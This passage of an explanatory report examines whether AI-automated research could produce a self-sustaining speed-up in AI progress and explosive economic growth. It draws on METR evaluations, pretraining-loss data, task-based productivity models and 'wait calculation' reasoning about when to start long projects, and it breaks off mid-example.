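Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a gain in efficiency. Some new algorithms help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% at a small scale and fourfold in a run 100,000 times as large. If a company discovers the technique and then buys far more chips, its measured efficiency gains will include one it couldn't have had on its old chips. A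 feedback loop that runs on software alone has no such growth in chips, so the past return to research overstates the loop's strength.

Davidson thinks the correction is small. He guesses that companies compare each new model with methods only a few months old, and training runs don't grow much in that time. In another of his invented examples, the yearly gain falls from about threefold to 2.5-fold once training compute is held fixed. He asks companies to publish the figures that would show how large the correction is.

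### What weakens the loop

The elasticities can fall as AI takes over more of the work. Suppose people must do a tenth of the research, and AI does the rest instantly. Research then runs at most ten times as fast, and further improvements in AI add nothing until AI can take over some of the remaining tenth.

That remainder may well be judgement about what to work on. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write. A researcher stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents' success rates have generally risen during 2026, so this limit is not fixed.

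Computing power for experiments is harder to replace. About 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and almost all the rest went to experiments. A much larger AI workforce would produce more ideas than the company has chips to test. Chan and colleagues write that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, which suggests that experiments needn't grow that fast, but the evidence is thin.

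Better data may matter more than better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one model design and one text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with different combinations of them. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If large models follow the same pattern, an AI that does research but only invents better designs will miss most of the gains. Some improvements to data, such as filtering out bad text, also work only once. But AI can produce its own training material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In biology, it must often wait for slow and costly real-world experiments.

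Training time also limits how fast the feedback loop can run. Training runs can take three months or more, so each new generation of models takes at least that long unless companies find ways to keep improving the same model.

Chan and colleagues counter that AI could greatly enlarge the research workforce. If AI reached the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands. Many of these AI researchers would duplicate one another's work or wait for experiments, but the increase is so large that research could speed up a great deal even if most of it were wasted.

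### Temporary spurts

The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. Cunningham and colleagues consider this likely, because AI will be better at some parts of model development than others.

Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. If AI makes the second part ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls from 2 units to 1.1, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even if the second part needed none, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would look explosive during the first few improvements and then stall until AI could also help with the first part.

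Natural ceilings have a similar effect. If a piece of low-level software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with the basic design of models, where checking an idea takes an expensive training run.

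People planning long projects can easily mistake a spurt for a lasting change in the growth rate, and recent progress at Anthropic shows how hard the two are to distinguish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up over the next year.

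In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. The estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

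A pseudonymous writer offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited AI assistance then, because coding agents weren't good enough. Anthropic's models had no such speed-up until late 2025. So each company's pace has doubled once, with roughly steady progress before and after. If Anthropic's pace doubled because it adopted the same training methods later, the doubling provides little evidence about the feedback loop. If AI assistance caused most of the doubling, the pace should rise again as the assistance improves, whereas the effect of a new training method should level off.

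A second doubling at Anthropic still wouldn't prove that the loop sustains itself. Whether it does depends on what would happen if companies stopped buying more chips, and AI assistance has improved partly because they bought more.

### Narrow and broad ability

The feedback loop requires only the abilities that AI research uses. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which produces value in the rest of the economy. Broad capability doesn't appear in the condition for efficiency, so in principle a company's AI could improve its own algorithms faster and faster while remaining mediocre at running a factory or caring for patients.

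Each 1% gain in efficiency may also bring a smaller gain in broad capability than the last. Cunningham and colleagues add a third term to the condition, which measures how the benefit to broad capability changes as efficiency rises. If the benefit shrinks, the term is negative, and the sum for broad capability can be below 1 while the sum for efficiency is above it. For example, if the terms for the research loop sum to 1.2 and the third term is −0.3, the sum for broad capability is 0.9. Efficiency growth then speeds up while the growth of broad capability slows.

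Such a split could arise if AI could learn to optimise programs from automatic tests but had to learn other work from scarce real-world data. Progress would then be very uneven. AI might solve old problems in mathematics and find new materials by computation while improving slowly in messier fields.

Some measurements already show uneven progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that three of its four measures accelerated when reasoning models appeared, but an index based on a test called WeirdML V2 did not. The test gives models five attempts to write working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that the index kept its steady trend because companies haven't directed their recent training at such restricted conditions.

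The gap between narrow and broad AI capability may not last. A narrow system working to raise a benchmark score could discover a method that lets AI learn new jobs from very few examples, and broad capability would then catch up quickly. Someone who works in a field where results are hard to check can reasonably expect AI to affect it later than programming, but can't count on much warning.

### The slower loop through revenue and chips

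Better AI also earns money, which pays for more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a working paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, provides the mathematics for combining this loop with the research loop. As Cunningham and colleagues describe the method, it starts with a matrix showing how much 1% more of each input speeds up the growth of every other. Its largest eigenvalue measures how strongly the inputs reinforce one another overall, and growth accelerates if that value is above 1.

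In the case of AI, the condition becomes a sum of three parts:

research loop + revenue that buys training chips and data + revenue that buys chips for research > 1

The first part is bc/(1 − a), the same loop as before. The second part works even if algorithms never improve, since more chips and data make models more capable. The third part allows for more experiments and more AI researchers.

The three parts have to exceed 1 only when added together. With a gain of 9% per ECI point, the research loop comes to a little under 0.6, so the economic parts would have to contribute a little over 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the economic parts. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, but investors pay for most of their spending because they expect later profits. If investors lost confidence, spending on chips could fall even while AI kept improving.

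This loop is slower because a company must build data centres and chip factories before it can use them. Opposition adds delay. In the United States, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Chan and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues as saying that fast enough automation of research in both software and hardware could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

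Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, which gave the three-year estimate of takeoff, had already combined software, hardware and investment. Davidson multiplied physical computing power by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", and made assumptions about how much of it AI would need to automate each share of the economy's cognitive tasks. As AI automated more tasks in the model, it sped up research on software and chips and attracted more investment, which raised effective compute further.

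In 2023 Davidson had to guess at nearly all of this, because AI did little research. The newer estimates use companies' records of agents at work, measured growth in efficiency and surveys of engineers. They also cover only AI research, which may be automated well before most other work. The calculation that the pace rises tenfold within a year and a half starts only when AI can do all AI research, whereas Davidson's three years cover the rise from 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks, so neither figure can replace the other. Davidson's model still helps explain how the loops fit together, but better data has begun to replace the assumptions behind its dates and speeds.

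### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released data that seemed to show a sharp acceleration. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use this measure to set shared safety standards. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower figure is better.

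*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's released models on OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

That doesn't mean AI capability is growing seven times as fast, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable.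 The slow fall in loss before 2026 therefore understates earlier progress and makes the break look larger.

The measurements may also be flawed. Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested its models on only a small amount of text.

If the break is real, the loop is one possible cause, and a backlog of ordinary research is another. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong thread, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI president Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, once the company had solved its problems, it could apply two years of human discoveries and a large stock of unused computing power within a few months. Without claiming to know that this happened,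 gw treats it as the default explanation.

Loss figures from more companies will help, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve on 4 December. But a curve of loss against time can't separate the effect of AI researchers from that of more chips or a larger staff. Testing the condition for self-sustaining acceleration would require companies to report how much of each input went into every model. Over the next year or two, a loss curve alone may still show whether the faster fall in loss came from a backlog of work or a feedback loop. If OpenAI was catching up on delayed work, loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its old ideas and spare chips. If AI research is driving the fall, loss should keep falling at the new pace or faster, even without another large increase in computing power.

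## From AI capability to productivity growth

A faster feedback loop at an AI company raises national productivity only when people elsewhere use its models to produce more from the same labour and capital. Economists usually estimate this effect by treating the economy as a list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract, unloading a lorry or taking a patient's history. AI makes some tasks cheaper, which frees workers and machines for others.

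### Adding up cheaper tasks

Suppose a task accounts for 5% of all spending in the economy, and AI cuts its cost by 40%. The economy can then produce what it did before with 2% fewer resources, so output can rise by about 2%. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, for small changes in an efficient economy, you can add up such savings across tasks regardless of how the tasks depend on one another.

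In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, and separately Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, used this approach to forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity over ten years. Both forecasts multiply four numbers:

productivity gain = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving × labour share

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do. The profitable share is the fraction of those tasks that firms would find worth automating, and the cost saving is the average saving per automated task. The labour share is included because AI saves on wages, which are only part of the cost of production. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the two sets of inputs.

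| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Aghion and Bunel's forecast is ten times Acemoglu's, although none of their inputs is more than three times his. The exposed share matters most. If Acemoglu had used an exposed share of 60% and kept his other inputs, his forecast would have been 2%.

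The formula leaves out new products and faster research. It also becomes less accurate for large changes, because spending shifts between tasks as some get cheaper. Other forecasts, made in 2023 before either paper came out, were just as far apart. According to a table in Tom Cunningham (2025), McKinsey expected AI to add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, Goldman Sachs 1.5, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek 2.8.

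### Weak links

A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) attributes this to what he calls weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The idea comes partly from the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle, regardless of how good the other parts were.

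Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build their model of growth on this idea. If all tasks are equally important, their production function comes down to

Y = [average of y^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where y is the output of a single task and Y is total output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. At σ = 0.5 the formula is simply the harmonic mean, Y = 1 / (average of 1/y).

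Suppose each task's output, y, starts at 1, so total output is also 1. AI then makes output unlimited on half the tasks, so 1/y falls to 0 for that half and stays at 1 for the rest. The average of 1/y is now ½, and total output, its reciprocal, is 2. If AI had made those tasks only ten times as productive, total output would have been 1.82, so all further progress on them can add only another 10%.

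In that calculation, the people who used to do the free tasks stay idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks, the output of those tasks doubles, and total output rises to 4. In general, when a share s of tasks becomes free, output is multiplied by (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)) if the freed workers stay idle and by (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ)) if they all move.

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.2, workers idle | σ = 0.2, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers idle | σ = 0.5, workers move |
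|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.07 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 1.4 | 5.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 18 | 10 | 100 |

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that printed Jones's essay, reports one of Jones's illustrative calculations. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which Jones takes to be 50% of economic inputs, GDP would rise by 19%. The formula gives the same figure when σ is 0.2 and the freed workers stay idle. If they could all do useful work elsewhere, output would more than double. The result therefore depends heavily on whether displaced workers can move into other occupations, which has little to do with how capable AI is.

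The large gains also come late in the process of automation. In the right-hand column, automating the first quarter of tasks raises output by about 80%, while going from 75% to 90% of tasks automated multiplies it sixfold.

Each row of the table shows a one-time rise in the level of output. Once the automated tasks are free, output grows only as fast as people improve at the others. For growth to stay high, machines must keep taking over new tasks, and Jones and Tonetti find that most past growth came about this way. Since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If no new tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of the growth in American business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

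In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy develop as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even in that case, growth explodes only after machines take over the last weak links.

Critics mostly dispute the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest case. The blogger expects automation to come earlier and growth to reach at least 30% by then. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each side takes weak links. History can't settle the disagreement because no earlier technology threatened to take over almost every task at once.

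### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use a task model with σ = 0.5, and add limited capital and workers who need time to change jobs. They describe three scenarios but don't say how likely each one is. In their model, growth without AI is 2% a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
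| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP in January 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of the work in the economy. Total factor productivity is only 13% higher than without AI, but GDP is 32% higher, because high returns attract investment and the capital stock grows by more than half. If the supply of capital responded less to returns, with an elasticity of 1 instead of 3, GDP would be 21% higher.

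Much of the 15% growth comes from AI spreading to more cognitive work, which makes up 62% of employment. In the model, AI can spread no further once it does all of that work, so part of the boom is a one-time increase spread over several years. Faster research contributes almost nothing by 2030, raising the stock of ideas by 0.6% even in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably too low, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes self-improving AI as a likely cause of the extreme scenario. The model represents such AI only by assuming that AI can do more tasks by 2030.

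Most forecasters expect growth closer to the modest scenario. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts by governments and private firms. Respondents also expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, so they evidently think AI capability takes time to raise GDP.

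### The case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue in Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* that AI could remove the limit labour has always placed on growth. An economy can build more machines, but it can't quickly produce more people to work with them. If AI systems can replace people, the economy can build workers too. If those workers are cheap, people will spend much of their extra income on making more of them, and the effective workforce will grow by more than 10% a year.

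Korinek and colleagues assume that, before AI, producing $1 of output a year takes $3.50 of capital, 5% of which wears out annually. Investing 24.5% of output then makes the capital stock grow by 2% a year. Investing much more wouldn't raise growth for long, because each worker can use only so many machines. If machines could do all the work, and $1.20 of chips, robots and buildings were enough to produce $1 of output a year, the same investment rate would give growth of 15% a year for as long as land and materials held out.

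This would be a one-time step up in the growth rate. If the artificial workers also did research, growth would keep accelerating through the feedback that Roodman describes for output as a whole.

But growth depends heavily on the cost of the machines. If they lost 20% of their value each year, as fast-changing computer equipment might, growth in the example would fall to almost zero unless people invested more. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation assumes that computing costs no more than today and that running an AI takes about as much computation as a human brain. They acknowledge substantial uncertainty about the running costs.

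Growth may also take off before automation is complete. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in Epoch AI's model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating 50–70% of them. The 20% result is fairly close to Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where AI does 30% of the work and growth is 15%.

Jones and Tonetti get slower growth partly because they assume that firms switch a task from workers to machines when the two cost the same. The switch then saves nothing at first, and the benefit grows as the machines improve. In the extreme scenario, AI more than halves the cost of each task as soon as a firm adopts it. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues assume smaller gains of 35–57%, based on field trials and leading firms. These are still well above zero, so Jones and Tonetti's assumption may be too cautious for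 the work AI already does.

Other economists doubt that the models apply to such extreme conditions. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* quotes Matt Clancy, who calculates that ten years of 20% growth would equal about 90 years of progress at the twentieth-century pace. He doubts that simplified models remain reliable so far outside historical experience. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* quotes Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's earlier work on explosive growth. Jones thinks that the better a technology gets, the more its users struggle with whatever it can't do.

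Moll and Imas accept that standard theory allows explosive growth, and show it in a textbook model. They ask readers to think first about how rich people will be. An economy growing at 4.7% a year, close to their baseline of 4–5%, doubles in 15 years. At 16.6% a year, it grows to ten times its size in 15 years and a hundred times in 30. Moll and Imas have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

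They list five conditions that must all hold for double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
- Customers can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

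The condition about spending is the least obvious. When σ is 0.5 and the cost of a task falls by 99%, spending on it falls by 90% relative to spending on other tasks. GDP growth then depends increasingly on goods that AI hasn't made cheaper, such as land or a nurse's personal attention.

A short boom doesn't seem to require all five conditions. The extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with almost no help from faster research, so a year or two of double-digit growth needs less than Moll and Imas suggest. Their case is stronger against a decade of such growth. It is also stronger for 2030 than for 2040, since the gains from automation are largest when few slow tasks are left. Even 4–5% growth in the next few years would require much faster adoption than anyone has measured so far.

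### What the statistics show

So far the measured effects are small. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but that most of the increase came before generative AI could have caused it. Adoption is rising quickly, though most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They nevertheless think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity. They did most of the analysis in June 2026.

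Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, is slightly more positive. He told the Chinese news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that AI had perhaps added half a percentage point to American productivity in total since 2019. He expects productivity to grow about 2.5% a year. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that his calculations for 2024 and 2025 showed no AI miracle, and that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026.

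The task formula suggests that the effect should still be hard to see. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of tasks and did about 10% of the work within them. With labour earning 60% of income and a cost saving of 0.35 (in logarithms), the gain in total factor productivity is

0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.003, or 0.3%

A gain that small, spread over two or three years, would not stand out from the normal variation in productivity statistics. All three scenarios start from the same use of AI in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them comes after 2027. Today's weak figures therefore fit the extreme scenario nearly as well as the modest one.

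Spending on AI is much easier to see. According to Fortune (2025), investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Furman, who did the calculation, cautioned that the economy would probably still have grown without the investment boom, because lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries.

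Investment in a data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later uses the building. Construction also uses labour and materials, so output and inputs rise together. Productivity rises only when the finished data centre helps people produce more from the same amount of labour and capital.

Even the effect of data centre spending on GDP has been modest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on them was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to GDP because it is counted as investment and then subtracted as an import. The buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Adding the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend more,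 brings the total to 0.6%.

These figures exclude any productivity gains from AI, of which Furman sees only small and debatable signs. They may also be too low, since Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to produce small responses, partly because economists estimated it from calm periods. But some of the money came at the expense of other projects. Private investment outside data centres and computing and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

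In the model, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year if the boom ended and its stock market gains disappeared. Productivity gains would mostly survive, because firms would still know how to use AI. A planner who treats the current spending boom as the start of a lasting rise in growth could therefore badly misjudge demand in 2035.

### Sudden capability, gradual productivity

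Capability can jump while productivity rises smoothly, because productivity growth depends on how fast firms adopt AI. Suppose a new AI system raises the share of tasks AI can do from 14% to 50% overnight. Firms then take ten years to apply it to 60% of the newly exposed work, and achieve the large cost savings of the extreme scenario. The task formula gives a productivity gain of about 10%, or one percentage point a year. If firms took three years instead, the gain would be more than three points a year, which most people would notice.

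Adoption is slow partly because it is costly at first. Furman describes some firms that have hired people to work out how to use AI but don't yet produce more, so their productivity has fallen. Most firms have barely started, and perhaps a tenth have already made large gains. Because firms move from one group to another at different times, national productivity is likely to rise gradually even if AI improves in leaps.

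Some long-term work depends mainly on AI capability. A programme to prove mathematical theorems or design new algorithms can lose its purpose within months of a better model's release, regardless of GDP growth. Other research depends less on capability alone. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a research project as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, so that tasks bottleneck one another, and AI does its share at no cost, then AI that does 90% of the tasks lets a fixed budget produce progress 100 times as fast. AI that does 30% of them only doubles the pace. A field that relies on slow experiments could stay close to that doubling long after AI has transformed theoretical work. The share of a field's tasks that AI can do is therefore a better guide for planning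 than national productivity or a general test of AI ability.

Preparation for dangerous uses of AI also depends on capability. Charles Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make the risks arrive sooner. Raising output requires improving nearly every link in the chain, whereas an attacker needs to break only one. AI that is superhuman at programming could help someone attack the financial system years before it noticeably raised productivity.

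A dam, a port or a pension fund depends much more on productivity and income across the economy than on AI capability itself. A leap in AI's ability to prove theorems hardly affects how much electricity a town will need in 2045, unless it leads to more data centres or a richer population. Spending on American power construction rose by 6% over the past year, probably in part to supply data centres, while other construction mostly fell. Demand from data centres helps the owner of a power line now, but the line's revenue over fifty years depends on whether people find enough uses for AI to keep paying for the electricity.

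The value of training depends on both AI capability and output growth. In the extreme scenario, AI quickly becomes able to do much of what office workers and professionals do, and by 2030 their wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been without it. Wages in other occupations are 34% higher, because a larger economy needs more of the work that AI can't do. A student who starts a long professional course in 2027 risks lower wages if AI capability jumps, while an apprentice electrician benefits mostly if output grows. However, the model doesn't account for rapid progress in robotics, so the electrician's advantage is more likely to hold in 2030 than over a whole career.

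## Starting a project now or waiting for better tools

In a field whose tools improve quickly, a team that starts late can finish first. A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus" follows a crew that travels for 500 years to Alpha Centauri and finds that people who left Earth later in faster ships already live there. In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) calculated when such a crew should leave. His method, the wait calculation, compares starting a project now with starting later, when better tools would make the work faster.

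Kennedy's example is a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. According to the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams, the trip would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second, about ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe. Suppose that top speeds double every hundred years.

| Years before departure | Length of trip in years | Arrival, in years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
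| 300 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 500 | 375 | 875 |
| 638 | 144 | 782 |
| 800 | 47 | 847 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1,012 |

The ship that leaves after 638 years arrives before any ship that leaves earlier or later. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's own figures, which are almost the same: a wait of about 635 years and a trip of 145 years.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly top speeds increase. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, compared a steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about one metre per second, with the Voyager 1 probe, which was leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres per second in 2015. Top speed had doubled about 14 times in 211 years, or once every 15 years. At that rate of growth, the crew bound for Barnard's Star should wait only about 137 years and would arrive in year 158.

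Heller doesn't claim that the trend will continue, and there are reasons to doubt that it will. Readers who commented on Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) pointed out that horses could outrun the first locomotive, and that spacecraft leaving Earth have hardly become faster since the 1960s. Progress in speed has also come in jumps. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push tiny sails with lasers, aims to reach 20% of the speed of light around 2040, while Heller's trend line doesn't reach that speed until 2191.

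### The 1/g rule

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for any project that must keep the tools it starts with. Suppose the project takes D years with today's tools, and tools improve at a continuous rate g. If the team waits s years, the work then takes De^(−gs) years, and the project ends at

finish = s + De^(−gs)

Another year of waiting costs a year, but it shortens the work by about g times its length. Waiting therefore helps as long as the work would take more than 1/g years. In calculus, the earliest finish comes where the derivative is zero:

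1 − gDe^(−gs) = 0, so De^(−gs) = 1/g

If the project would take less than 1/g years today, the team should start at once. Otherwise, it should wait until the project would take 1/g years, and then start. The wait is ln(gD)/g years, where D is the time the project would take if started today. D affects only the wait. For example, if 1/g is less than ten years, a ten-year project and a fifty-year project both take 1/g years once they begin, but the fifty-year one should begin later.

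| Improvement in tools | Longest project worth starting today (1/g) |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | 50 years |
| Doubling every 15 years | 22 years |
| Doubling every 18 months | 26 months |
| Doubling every year | 17 months |
| Tripling every year | 11 months |
| Tenfold every year | 5 months |

The second row uses Heller's rate. A probe travelling at 20% of the speed of light would take about 21.5 years to reach Alpha Centauri, so once such a probe exists, there is no reason to wait for a faster one.

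The third row comes from an earlier and less serious paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, which Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers at the University of Arizona wrote in two days in 1999. It assumes that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months. Someone with a 40-month calculation could then wait two years, buy a new computer and finish just as early. For a 41-month calculation, the best plan is to wait a year, which saves about three months. Waiting saves a lot of time only on projects several times longer than 1/g.

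The case for waiting also depends on tools continuing to improve for as long as the team waits. *Simulations* (2012), which gives scientists similar advice about when not to compute, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

### The longest useful training run

AI companies face the same choice when they train a large model, because chips and training methods improve while the run is under way. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer with a fixed budget who wants as much computation as possible by a deadline, T. If the developer buys chips at time S, the total is

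computation = H(S) × (T − S)

where H(S) is how much computing per year the budget buys at that time. A later start gives better chips but less time to use them. If H grows at rate g, the best run lasts 1/g years, as in Kennedy's problem.

Under 2022 trends, the limit on the length of a training run was 3.6 years if only chips improved, 1.2 years if algorithms improved too, and 6.5 months if the developer could also raise more money by waiting. But a developer can spend new money on extra chips during a run, which removes that last reason to wait. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer can keep adding chips but must stay with the training method it chose at the start. The limit in that case is about ten months.

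Epoch AI, the research group that published the model, has since updated the inputs. Algorithms now become about three times as efficient each year, and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. These rates give a g of 1.40 and a limit of 8.6 months, with a plausible range of 6 to 14. The training runs of leading language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year and would reach the limit around May 2027. If algorithmic efficiency were growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the limit would be under five months.

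In 2023, a project that paired students with Epoch AI researchers tested the model on records of 95 training runs. The longest took six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the limit on run length, by then 5.4 months. But developers didn't seem to be making the trade-off in the model. Their chips were on average two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the computing they got per dollar, and longer runs didn't use worse chips than shorter ones.

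This is partly because a new generation of chips appears only every year or two, so a developer who delays a run by a few months usually gets the same chips. The company can also keep using its chips after the run, which makes a late purchase less wasteful than the model implies. The project concluded, with more than 95% confidence, that the model doesn't describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs. One Epoch AI researcher later agreed that companies mostly weigh the gain from longer training against the drawbacks of a late release, but still expected a limit of about a year on training runs to roughly hold.

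The limit is more useful for ruling out very long runs than for predicting how long actual runs will last. A company that locked in its methods for three years would very probably lose to one that started two years later. Runs have stayed under nine months, but this is weak evidence for the model, since competition to release new products would also keep them short.

### Projects that can adopt new tools midway

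Many projects can switch to better tools partway through, unlike a starship, which can't change engines on the way. In a comment under One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, a reader observes that a team working with AI can switch to each new model and keep its data, its tests and its understanding of the problem. A project is upgradable if it can adopt better tools without losing the work already done.

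Suppose a project needs ten years at today's speed, and a new AI system makes the work five times as fast from year 3.

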